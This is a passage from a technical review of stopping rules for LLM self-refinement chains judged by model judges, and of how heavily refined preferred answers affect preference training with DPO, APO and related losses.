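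Cayir and colleagues conclude that the judge was guessing by then, but ties could also explain the result. The prompt gives ties to answer B, so if the judge scored both versions equally every time and their order was random, it would pick each one half the time. In that case, counting ties as rejections would make the rule much more reliable.

High agreement doesn't show that the judge is right, either. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

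To see what unreliable verdicts do to a chain, suppose an answer has stopped improving and every further revision is worthless. If the judge accepts each one with probability $p$, the expected number accepted before the first rejection is

$$p+p^2+p^3+\dots=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and 4 when $p$ is 0.8. A cap of ten further rounds only reduces the 4 to 3.6. The consistency test suggests that values of $p$ this large are plausible late in a chain, although it doesn't measure $p$ directly, because many of the revisions in the test may have been real improvements.

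### Asking for a second approval

One remedy is to accept a revision only if the judge approves it twice. If the two verdicts are independent, $p^2$ replaces $p$ in the formula, and the expected number of worthless revisions falls from 1 to 0.33 or from 4 to 1.78.

Two verdicts are rarely independent, though. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both approve a worthless revision is

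$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated this correlation for juries made up of one model asked repeatedly. On LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, it was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Kohli found an average of 0.39 for nine different models. Putting these values into the formula gives the following numbers of worthless revisions per chain.

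| Approvals required | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Two, independent | 0.33 | 1.78 |
| Two, from different models ($\rho=0.39$) | 0.53 | 2.36 |
| Two, from the same model ($\rho=0.95$) | 0.95 | 3.81 |

Asking the same model again can therefore achieve almost nothing. A different model helps more, but the correlations were measured on other tasks and could be higher or lower for successive versions of one answer. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong at once.

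Requiring a second judge's approval also ends some chains too early. If one judge accepts a good revision 90% of the time, three good revisions in a row are all accepted with probability 0.73. If two such judges, acting independently, must both approve each revision, the probability falls to 0.53.

A developer can estimate $p$ by planting revisions that are known to be worthless or harmful and measuring what fraction the judge accepts. Kaliutau's study of altered commitments shows how this might work. Gemma 4 31B's approval rates in that study were 79% without the checklist and 24% with it. If these were values of $p$, they would mean 3.8 and 0.3 bad revisions per chain, respectively. The judges in the study weren't choosing the better version, so the numbers only illustrate the method.

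A planted test also needs revisions that the judge should accept, since a judge that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Kaliutau included passages that differed from the original only by an added heading, and the judges accepted 909 of the 924. For a refinement chain, the equivalent would be revisions that are real improvements.

### A score threshold

With a threshold, the rounds end as soon as an answer is good enough, so an initial answer that already meets it needs no revision. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) used this rule to improve preference data, although its refiner rewrites the instruction instead of the answer.

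In their pipeline, the model in training writes two answers to an instruction, and a reward model scores them as $R_1$ and $R_2$. The rounds end when

$$\min(R_1,R_2)\ge\tau$$

or after three rounds. Until then, GPT-4o assesses the instruction on seven criteria, such as clarity and answerability, and rewrites it. The model then writes two new answers.

With $\tau$ set to 0.13, the refined data raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after DPO from 11.9% to 18.8%. Lee and colleagues also tried thresholds between 0.05 and 0.15. DPO did best at about 0.13 and still did well above it, but SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model, got worse at the higher thresholds, perhaps because so much rewriting made the answers less varied.

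The paper describes the 0.13 threshold in one place as the top 30% of initial scores and in another as a level at which about 30% of instructions need refining. These descriptions conflict, so it's unclear how strict the threshold was. In a check on 30 instructions, the reward model's decision on whether to refine matched the majority of three human raters in 23 cases.

The main risk with a threshold is that the judge's scores are poorly calibrated. When a judge compares two versions, an error that affects every answer to a prompt equally cancels out. With a threshold, the same error affects when the chain ends. In the rice study, the crop scientists' average score peaked at 4.91 out of 7, while the language models gave the original advice 4.78. A loop using the models' scores and a threshold of 4.75, close to the scientists' peak, would have stopped before the first revision.

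A threshold can also be too high to reach. In the earlier five-round example, a threshold of 2.5 stops the chain at its best version, 2.9 stops it one round too late, and 3.5 never stops it.

### A minimum gain

Another option is to accept a new version only if its judge score is at least $\delta$ higher than the current one's, and to stop otherwise. In the five-round example, the judge's score rises by 1.4, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.0. With $\delta=0.4$, the first three revisions pass and the fourth fails, so the chain ends with the third, where quality peaks.

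This works because the example assumes that each revision gains 0.4 points from the judge's bias. A larger rise must include some real improvement.

In that example, any $\delta$ above 0.2 and up to 0.5 gives the same result. A developer using a real judge doesn't know its bias, and noise makes the rule less precise. With the same noise as before, a standard deviation of 0.5 per comparison, the minimum gain reduces the chance of accepting the harmful fourth revision from 66% to 34%. But it rejects the third revision, a small but real improvement, 42% of the time.

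One way to estimate the bias is with a placebo, an edit that changes the answer without making it better or worse. If $y$ is an answer and $y'$ is the same answer after the placebo edit, the estimate is

$$\hat b=\text{average of }[\,s(y')-s(y)\,]$$

With 100 answers and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the differences, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.1.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used a fixed, harmless padding string as a placebo. It measured a length bias of 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax, a stronger judge that still showed some bias.

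Another placebo leaves the answer unchanged but adds a note saying that someone has refined it. Any consistent change in score must therefore come from the note. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) calls this effect refinement-aware bias, and *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) included such notes among its seven tests of bias. The bias is particularly relevant to a chain, where a prompt may reveal which version is newer.

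Padding needs more care because it can make an answer slightly worse. To check for this, *Inside the Unfair Judge* had six computer science students rate 250 pairs of original and padded answers, with three ratings per pair. A developer could have people rate a few dozen placebo edits in the same way before relying on them.

A placebo measures only the bias it was designed to trigger. A refiner may find other features that the judge overrates, and may add more of them in some rounds than others. The alternative is to have people rate a sample of real chains and compare their scores with the judge's:

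$$\hat b_t=\text{average change in judge's score}-\text{average change in human score}$$

Both scores must use the same scale. In the rice study, the gap between the models' scores and the scientists' scores grew by 1.4 points over ten rounds, or about 0.14 per round. That average would be a reasonable first guess at $\delta$ for similar advice, but it comes from one chain and doesn't show any variation between rounds.

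### A small change between drafts

A chain can also stop when the refiner barely changes the answer. Checking this requires no judge and takes almost no compute. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the edit distance between two versions by the length of the longer one. It counts a text as stable when this normalised distance is below 0.02 and the word count changes by less than 3%, twice in a row.

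They had GPT-5.5 rewrite 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times each, with instructions to improve the writing and preserve the content. Every abstract became stable. This took an average of 2.4 rounds at the default temperature and 1.4 at temperature zero. At the default temperature, the average change closely followed

$$\Delta_t\approx0.0585\,e^{-0.923t}+0.007$$

The first term shrinks by about 60% each round. The second is a small amount of rewording that continues indefinitely, so a process that stops only when two drafts are identical may run for a long time.

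Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of each of ten abstracts and preferred the tenth rewrite every time. It gave every version full marks for technical accuracy, but its average style score rose from 3.5 out of 5 to 4.1 after the first rewrite and 5.0 by the tenth. Most of the editing happened early, so either the small late edits mattered a lot or the judge overrated them. It isn't clear which without human ratings.

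Stopping once the text is stable suits abstracts because they have a fixed amount of content. The rice advice gained new analysis in every round and might never have become stable. A stable answer can also be wrong, since a refiner will leave in place any error it can't find.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, measured change in meaning instead of characters. One model wrote an answer, another criticised it, and the first wrote a new draft. After each draft, the program computed the cosine distance between the embeddings $e_t$ and $e_{t-1}$ of the last two drafts:

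$$d_t=1-\cos(e_t,e_{t-1})$$

The loop stopped when this distance stayed below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. The test used 60 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several passages, and a small Llama model in every role. All the rules were applied to the same set of drafts. The table compares them with always running six rounds. A model judge scored quality from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens used | Change in quality |
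|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when meaning is stable | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Also ask a judge after each round | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always stop after three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |

The stability rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. Adding the judge ended the loop sooner but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because each judgement took so many. A simple three-round limit did as well as either. The first draft scored highest, though its lead could be due to chance. Shrivastava notes that HotpotQA answers are short and that one draft is often enough, so the loop had little to improve.

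One published example shows that the embedding distance between drafts can be small even when the answer is being padded. The question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, which needs only a yes or no, but the answer grew from 16 words to 82, then 110, then 162. The last draft was almost 50% longer than the one before it, yet the distance between them was only 0.007. A rule that stops when the distance is small can therefore end a chain of padding, but it returns the padded draft.

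### Expected gain against cost

A developer who knows what a better answer is worth can compare that with the price of another round. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat this as an optimal stopping problem, a standard type of problem in decision theory. Let $x$ be the score of the best version so far, from 0 to 1, $\beta$ the value of a perfect score, and $c$ the cost of a round. The value of being at round $k$ with score $x$ is

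$$V_k(x)=\max\big\{\beta x,\;-c+E[V_{k+1}(x')]\big\}$$

The first option is to stop and collect $\beta x$. The second is to run another round, subtract $c$, and face the same choice with a new best score $x'$. At the final round, the only option is to stop.

In general, the score at which stopping becomes worthwhile could differ from round to round. Hammar and colleagues prove that a single threshold is enough under three conditions:

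- The loop keeps the best version, so the score never falls.
- A higher score now never leads to a lower expected score next time.
- The expected gain gets smaller as the score rises.

Their proof also leads to a simple test. The loop should stop when one more round isn't worth its cost:

$$\beta\,E[x'-x]\le c$$

For example, if a perfect answer is worth a dollar and a round costs a cent, the loop should continue only while the expected gain from another round is more than 0.01.

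The researchers tested the rule on EffiBench, a set of programming tasks, with three small commercial models. In each round, the model wrote new code. Code that failed its tests scored 0, and working code scored higher if it ran quickly and used little memory. They ran ten rounds on 50 tasks and fitted a statistical model that predicts the next score from the current one. They used simulations to find the best threshold for each commercial model at each of four values of $\beta$.

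On 50 new tasks, the threshold rule had a higher average value after costs than fixed limits of one to six rounds and an earlier adaptive method in all 12 combinations. Most of the improvement in the code came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew steadily. No fixed limit was best throughout, because more rounds were worthwhile when quality was worth more.

This is strong evidence for the method where tests can measure quality. It is weaker evidence for essays or advice, because the forecast would include the judge's bias as if it were improvement. If the bias adds $b$ points per round, the expected gain in score stays at $b$ even after quality levels off. If $\beta b$ is greater than $c$, the rule then continues until it reaches the cap or the score can't go any higher. With the values of $\beta$ and $c$ above, a bias of just over 0.01 points per round is enough for this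 to happen.

Subtracting the estimated bias would correct this. The loop should then stop when the expected gain in score is no more than

$$b+\frac{c}{\beta}$$

This is a minimum-gain rule that also counts the price of a round, and it is applied to a forecast instead of to the revision the refiner has just written. It therefore depends on the same uncertain estimate of $b$.

### A decline on a held-out judge or human sample

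A held-out score that falls while the judge's score rises is a sign of over-optimisation, but a single fall may be noise. It is safer to stop only after several rounds without a new highest held-out score, and then use the version that scored highest.

Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend a procedure of this kind after the rice study:

1. Have experts rate every version in a small pilot.
2. Keep only the judges whose best version is within one round of the experts' choice, and exclude models from the refiner's family.
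3. On new answers, stop when the highest score from the remaining judges no longer improves.
4. Have an expert check only the version selected.

This rule is less demanding than a threshold because the judges only need to put versions in the right order. Yamaguchi and colleagues present it as practical guidance from one case and didn't test it on new chains. A judge that always chose round 3 would have passed their screening on most criteria, so the pilot should include chains that peak at different rounds.

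If the developer uses a held-out judge's scores to decide when to stop, those scores help select the final answer, so the judge's score for that answer will tend to be too high (the winner's curse). The developer needs another judge, or human raters, to measure how good the selected answers are.

A developer can use human ratings of a sample of chains to set a limit for the rest, since rating every answer would defeat the purpose of an automatic pipeline. Raters score every version in the sample, and the developer stops all other chains at the round with the highest average score. If the change from one round to the next varies between chains with a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 chains are enough to estimate the average change to within about 0.2 points. A fixed limit set this way is better informed, but it will still allow too many rounds for some answers and too few for others.

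### Ending the search and choosing what to keep

Stopping early can also miss later improvements. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) found late gains when models repeatedly revised skills, which are written instructions that guide an agent through a type of task. The study covers 14 combinations of model and benchmark, each with three runs that used different feedback and lasted up to ten rounds. The model made at most four small edits per round, so the revisions were light, but they changed instructions rather than answers.

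Runs ended early after five unsuccessful rounds in a row. If a new skill scored lower on a set of validation questions, the next round started again from the current skill. The program kept the best skill separately and replaced it only when a new one scored strictly higher.

Stopping at the first revision that fails to improve the score can miss a better skill later. In the first four rounds, 38 of 167 revisions set a new best score, compared with 17 of 221 afterwards. But of the 11 revised skills finally selected using the validation questions, 6 first appeared in rounds 6 to 9. In one run with GPT-5.5, the score was 81.0 after the first round, the next seven revisions did not beat it, and the ninth round reached 82.0.

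Luck alone could produce a similar pattern. If every version, including the original, were equally good and differed only by luck, early revisions would set most of the new records because they would have few versions to beat. The final record, however, would be equally likely to come from any round. Over ten rounds, about 64% of new records would fall in the first four, compared with the 69% that Liu and colleagues found.

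Nine of the 11 selected skills also did better on separate test questions, by up to 37.7 points, so luck can't explain all the gains. But it may explain some late ones, such as the rise from 81.0 to 82.0, which was two more correct answers out of 200. On a mathematics benchmark, the skill selected for GPT-5.5 gained 5.7 points in validation but lost 6.6 on the test.

Persisting is also less useful in answer refinement than in skill revision, where each round brought new evidence about which tasks the agent had failed. A refiner working on one answer often has only the same text and the same critic. Giving it new information might change that. Cayir and colleagues suggest switching to a different refiner when a chain is about to end, but they didn't test this.

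A refinement chain could still allow several failed attempts before stopping. If each attempt has a 25% chance of producing a real improvement, three attempts find one 58% of the time. The drawback is that each attempt is another chance to accept something worthless. When no real improvement is left and the chain ends only after $m$ rejections in a row, the expected number of worthless revisions accepted is

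$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^m}-1$$

When further revisions are worthless and the judge accepts each with probability $p$, the stopping rule determines how many are accepted on average. With $p=0.5$ and no cap on rounds, stopping after three consecutive rejections instead of one raises this average from 1 to 7. With $p=0.1$, it rises only from 0.11 to 0.37. Extra attempts therefore make sense only with a judge that rarely accepts worthless revisions.

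Refine-n-Judge uses one verdict both to end the chain and to decide which version to keep. Separating these decisions makes stopping late less harmful. In the five-round example, a developer could run every round and then have an accurate held-out judge choose the version from round 3. The extra rounds would add expense but wouldn't make the chosen version worse. The original judge would pick a version from round 4 or 5, because those have the highest scores.

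To estimate how much quality could improve with better selection, Shrivastava chose the draft with the highest judge score for each question. This raised average quality from 0.670 to 0.785, a far larger gain than any stopping rule achieved. However, Shrivastava used the same judge scores to select the drafts and to measure the gain. If all six drafts were equally good and the scores had noise with a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest would produce an apparent gain of about the same size. Scoring the selected drafts again with a separate judge would show how much of the gain was real.

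## What a model learns from heavily improved preferred answers

The version of each answer that a developer keeps becomes the preferred answer in a training pair. What the model learns from the pair depends on how the two answers differ, how likely the model was to write each one, and which loss the developer uses. Few studies have trained models on revised answers, so most of the evidence below comes from pairs of answers that models wrote separately.

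### The model learns whatever separates the two answers

DPO can lower its loss by using any difference that marks the preferred answer, including irrelevant ones such as length or formatting. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, checked how closely the changes in a model's answers after training match the differences in its training pairs. They used GPT-4o mini to identify the three most prominent differences between the answers in each of 200 pairs, and then between answers Llama 2 7B wrote before and after training. The possible differences included 11 relevant features, such as truthfulness, and 21 irrelevant ones, such as tone. The more often a difference appeared in the training pairs, the more often it appeared between the model's old and new answers, whether or not it was relevant.

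Another of their experiments labelled the same pairs of answers in two ways. Gemma 2 9B wrote one answer in each pair and Mistral 7B wrote the other. When a reward model chose the preferred answer, training raised Llama 3.2 1B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.2% to 20.0%. When Gemma's answer was always labelled as preferred because Gemma is the stronger model, the win rate fell to 10.3%. Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and the trained model picked up such habits.

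In refined data, the refiner often wrote every preferred answer and none of the rejected ones, so any habit of the refiner's distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones almost perfectly. More rounds of whole-answer rewriting probably make the problem worse, because each round can replace more of the original wording.

Huang and Goyal propose a measure of how much of the difference within a pair is useful, called the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

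$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r)-0.5}{e+p+1}$$

Here $r$ is the preferred answer's lead in reward-model score, $e$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p$ is the absolute difference between the two answers' log-probabilities before training. Suppose one round of revision gives a lead of 1 point and a total distance of 50, and ten rounds give a lead of 1.5 points and a distance of 300. The one-round pair's DCRM is more than four times as high, even though its preferred answer scores lower.

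Across the trained models, DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the score lead alone. Using DCRM to choose pairs from existing samples, instead of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, raised Llama 3.2 1B's win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%, but Llama 2 7B gained only 0.05 points. Choosing pairs by distance alone lowered Llama 2's win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%, because the paired answers were almost identical and left little to learn.

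DCRM counts the preferred answer's whole score lead as useful, including any part that comes from features the reward model overrates. A developer who uses that reward model to refine answers would need a different one to calculate DCRM.

### Why pairing the highest score with the lowest stopped helping

A larger score gap between the preferred and rejected answers is not always better either. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied the usual practice of sampling several answers and pairing the highest-scoring one with the lowest. In two versions each of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, performance after training fluctuated or declined as the number of samples per prompt grew from 5 to 200.

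To find out why, they took 200 answers to each prompt and picked seven: the highest- and lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations ($\sigma$) above and below it. They trained each model 21 times, once for each possible pair. The best results came from pairing a preferred answer at the maximum or near $\mu+2\sigma$ with a rejected answer near $\mu-2\sigma$. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the pair at $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu-2\sigma$ gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points above the usual method. Pairs with a small gap in score did badly, and the win rate was only 34.6% with the rejected answer at $\mu+\sigma$.

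The recommended remedy is to keep the highest-scoring of all the samples as the preferred answer, but to take the rejected answer from only five random samples. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and its first row comes from an earlier paper.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
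| Highest of 5 | Lowest of 5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| Highest of 400 | Lowest of 400 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 34.5 |
| Highest of 400 | Lowest of 5 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 37.3 |

The remedy changes only the rejected answer, so this study isn't evidence that over-scored preferred answers harm training. Results improved as the preferred answer's score rose, except for a slight drop for one model between 100 and 200 samples. However, using 80 times as many samples added only 0.9 points on the length-controlled measure.

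Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the pairs with the widest gap had the lowest training loss but not the best results. Perhaps an extremely bad answer is so easy to recognise that the model learns little from the pair about what makes a good answer better. These results suggest that a refinement pipeline should avoid pairing a polished answer with the worst one from a large pool. Liquid AI takes its rejected answer from only six or seven candidates, which is close to what the study recommends.

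The study can't show what happens with preferred answers refined over many rounds, because the model wrote even the best of 400 samples unaided. The benchmarks also used a GPT-4 model as the judge, so they could miss a bias that this judge shares with the reward model.

### Pushing the model towards text it would rarely write

Preference training mostly changes how often a model does things it can already do, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026). A refined answer may be something the model cannot yet produce. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that before training, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave a high likelihood to its own answers and a low likelihood to CLAIR's revisions. Training shifted the model towards the revisions, but the model was still more likely to write its original answers.

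This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how much training changes the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose the revision's log-probability starts 40 below the original's, and training narrows the gap by 5. The loss falls as much as it would if the two answers had started equally likely, but the model is still far more likely to produce the original.

One way to keep the preferred answer close to what the model in training can already produce is to have that model write it. In *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025), the model answers a question, a teacher model supplies a hint, and the model writes a new answer with the hint in its prompt, rather than editing the first. The second answer becomes the preferred one. Its wording should be closer to the model's own than a stronger model's would be. But an answer that is likely with the hint may still be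 unlikely without it, and the trained model has to work without hints.

A model's own answers don't always make the best training data. In Huang and Goyal's experiments, Llama 2 7B did best when trained on pairs of its own answers, scoring 22.4% compared with 15.9% for pairs from Gemma 2. But Llama 3.2 1B did slightly better with Gemma 2's pairs, scoring 24.6% compared with 22.8% for its own.

### When both answers become less likely

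DPO can also make both answers in a pair less likely, as NVIDIA found and *DPO-Shift* (2025) confirmed on a test set. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a drop in the preferred answer's likelihood "likelihood displacement", because the lost probability has to go to other answers.

Preference training can make much worse answers more likely. In one experiment, training the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and made "Yes" more likely. In another, using DPO to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

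Their theory is that displacement gets worse as the two answers become more alike inside the model. When the two are nearly the same, the push towards one and the push away from the other mostly cancel out, and what remains may favour a third answer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a preferred answer also made close paraphrases of it more likely. By the same logic, making a rejected answer less likely could also make a preferred answer that closely resembles it less likely.

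In the extreme case, a refiner only adds to an answer. The text shared by both versions cancels out of the DPO loss, so the loss doesn't push the model to keep writing that text, even if it is the best part of the answer.

CLAIR makes the two answers similar on purpose, but its small edit distances don't show that its pairs are especially risky. Razin and colleagues measured similarity using the model's internal representations, and found that measures based on shared tokens did not identify the pairs causing the most displacement. Similar answers make it clearer which change was an improvement, but the developer may need a different loss to stop both answers from becoming less likely. Removing the riskiest pairs also works, and in the refusal experiment it prevented the damage more effectively than adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

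### DPO-Positive and bounded losses

DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred answer has become less likely than it was before training:

$$\ell_{\text{DPOP}}=-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)-\lambda\max\{0,-\Delta(y_w)\}\big]\Big)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 and the rejected answer's by 7. The difference is 5, so DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47 even though the preferred answer has become less likely. With $\lambda=2.5$, the penalty is also 5, which cancels the difference and keeps the loss at 0.69.

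In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) chose DPO-Positive for a Polish language model after trying DPO and four other methods. They cite evidence that DPO-Positive has the greatest advantage over DPO when the preferred and rejected answers differ by only a few edits, but they report no direct comparison of their own.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the penalty doesn't go far enough. Once the preferred answer is back to its original likelihood, the penalty disappears, and the loss can keep falling just by making the rejected answer rarer. Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture:

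$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

The second term doesn't change during training, so making the rejected answer rarer can lower the loss only so far. After that, the loss can fall further only if the preferred answer becomes more likely. For a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the preferred answer provably keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability.

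### Anchored preference optimisation

Raising the preferred answer's likelihood helps only if that answer is better than what the model already writes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore designed anchored preference optimisation (APO), with two main versions:

$$\ell_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_l)\big)$$

$$\ell_{\text{down}}=\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_w)\big)-\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

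The developer chooses between APO-zero and APO-down by judging whether the data's preferred answers are better than the model's own. If they are, APO-zero is suitable, and it makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. If the model is already better than its data, APO-down is suitable. It makes both answers less likely but lowers the rejected answer's probability more.

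They tested the losses on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, where Llama 3 8B Instruct initially scored about 41%. The table shows the change in percentage points on two releases of the benchmark. "Best" is the highest-scoring of 18 checkpoints saved during training, and "average" is the mean across all 18.

| Preferred answer | Loss | June 2024, best | June 2024, average | August 2024, best | August 2024, average |
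|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two samples | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 |
| Better of two samples | APO-zero | +4.65 | +0.02 | +5.35 | +2.19 |
| Light revision (CLAIR) | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| Light revision (CLAIR) | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 |
| Fresh answer from GPT-4 Turbo | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 |
| Fresh answer from GPT-4 Turbo | APO-zero | −1.70 | −2.72 | −4.85 | −12.02 |

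The best gain, 7.65 points, closed 45% of the gap with GPT-4 Turbo. This overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same benchmark. APO-zero with revised answers still did best on the averages, which are a fairer measure. On the August release, though, its best result was only 0.9 points above DPO's on the same pairs. Ordinary samples did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a best gain of 7.6 points compared with 5.1 for CLAIR and APO-zero.

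The choice of loss also affected answer length. On AlpacaEval 2.0, training on the revised pairs made answers 966 characters longer with DPO and 520 longer with APO-zero.

APO-down made the model worse when the preferred answers were CLAIR's revisions, because it made good answers less likely. Over-refinement could cause the opposite problem. If ten rounds have made the preferred answers worse than the model's own, APO-zero will make those worse answers more likely, and a developer relying on the judge's rising score would have no warning.

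APO-zero didn't fix the problem with fresh answers either. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best for those, with gains of 2.45 and 5.05 points. After many whole-answer rewrites, a preferred answer may be more like a fresh answer than a light revision. If so, fine-tuning on the preferred answer alone, as Cayir and colleagues did, may be safer than training on pairs.

### Repeated training feeds the judge's preferences back into the data

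Many pipelines train a model, have it write new answers, judge them and train again. If the judge favours long answers, the next model writes longer ones, and the judge then picks the longest of those.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) saw this happen over three training cycles in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. In the second and third, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote two answers to each prompt and a reward model chose between them, with no revision. By the end, the model's answers averaged about 5,600 characters, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. In a long answer about why the Moon is visible by day, the model described the full Moon as "almost as luminous as the sun", though it is about 400,000 times dimmer.

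They countered this by adding the difference in length to the DPO loss:

$$\ell=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. When the preferred answer is longer, the extra term lowers the loss before the model has learned anything, so the pair has less influence. With their setting of $\alpha=0.02$, a preferred answer 50 tokens longer than the rejected one cuts the pair's initial weight from 0.5 to 0.27, and one 50 tokens shorter raises it to 0.73.

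| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| DPO on the original dataset | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 |
| Three cycles, no length term | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 |
| Three cycles, with length term | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 |

The length term brought answers back to about 2,000 characters and raised the length-controlled win rate by 5 points. But DPO on the original dataset still did best on Arena-Hard, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 72.0% before training to 65.8% after three cycles with the length term.

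The term would be a crude way to handle refined answers because it responds to how much text was added, not to whether the text is useful. If ten rounds add 200 tokens, the pair's initial weight falls to about 0.02, so the model learns almost nothing from it, even if the additions were useful. If a single sentence were added to the watermelon answer, the pair would keep most of its weight whether the sentence was the useful one about blockages or the needless one about summer fruit.

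Another approach is to update the judge between cycles. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the trained model's answers change. After each training cycle, they retrained the reward model to prefer the new model's answers to the old one's, leaving out pairs where it had scored the old answer much higher. Two cycles gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for three cycles of DPO with a fixed reward model.

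The reward model improved from 84.7% to 87.0% on RewardBench, and almost all of the gain came from reasoning questions. However, the loop uses no human judgement, so a bias that both models share can persist. Training stops when no checkpoint beats the previous model in at least 60% of comparisons, but the reward model also judges those comparisons. Shi and colleagues warn that unlimited cycles could still lead to over-optimisation.

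### Using unreliable comparisons to repair the dataset

A developer with an unreliable judge could also avoid training on its comparisons directly. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, use each comparison only to decide which answer stays in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. Despite the name, their method replaces whole answers and doesn't revise them. One cycle works as follows:

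1. Split the dataset in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it didn't see.
3. Have the judge compare each new answer with the current one.
4. Replace the answers that lost, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with the verdicts the judge is most confident about.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the updated dataset.

The researchers simulated unreliable supervision by having small models write the original answers and judge the comparisons. In four settings covering mathematics, database code and instruction following, DPO improved the larger models little or not at all, while label refinement improved them steadily. DPO did help when the judge was reliable.

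They trace the difference to $\beta$. With unreliable comparisons, a small $\beta$ led to over-optimisation, and a large one kept the model too close to its starting point to correct its errors. Label refinement moved the model further from its starting point than DPO did, without the same decline, so moving far is not harmful in itself. In label refinement, a wrong verdict leaves one bad answer in the dataset, which a later cycle can still replace.

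Label refinement again beat DPO over two cycles when people replaced the small models. Workers had one or two minutes to write each answer and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker had described a random forest, a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest, and the comparison step replaced that answer with a correct one.

The judge's comparisons were still necessary, because performance got worse when the researchers replaced answers without them. A refinement pipeline could use the same cap on replacements and retraining from scratch, though nobody has tested either with chains of revisions.

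### A test that would isolate the number of rounds

None of these studies trained models on different rounds of the same chains, so they can't show how many rounds are best for training. A direct test would train four copies of one model on the same prompts with the same loss. Each copy would use preferred answers from a different round, either 0 (the original answer), 1, 3 or 10.

Several details matter:

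- **The rejected answer** should be the same in all four datasets. It can't be the original, because the round 0 pair would then contain the same answer twice. A separate, weaker sample from the same model would work.
- **Every chain** should run for ten rounds, carrying the current version forward whenever the judge rejects a revision. Otherwise the round 10 dataset would contain only the prompts where refinement was going well.
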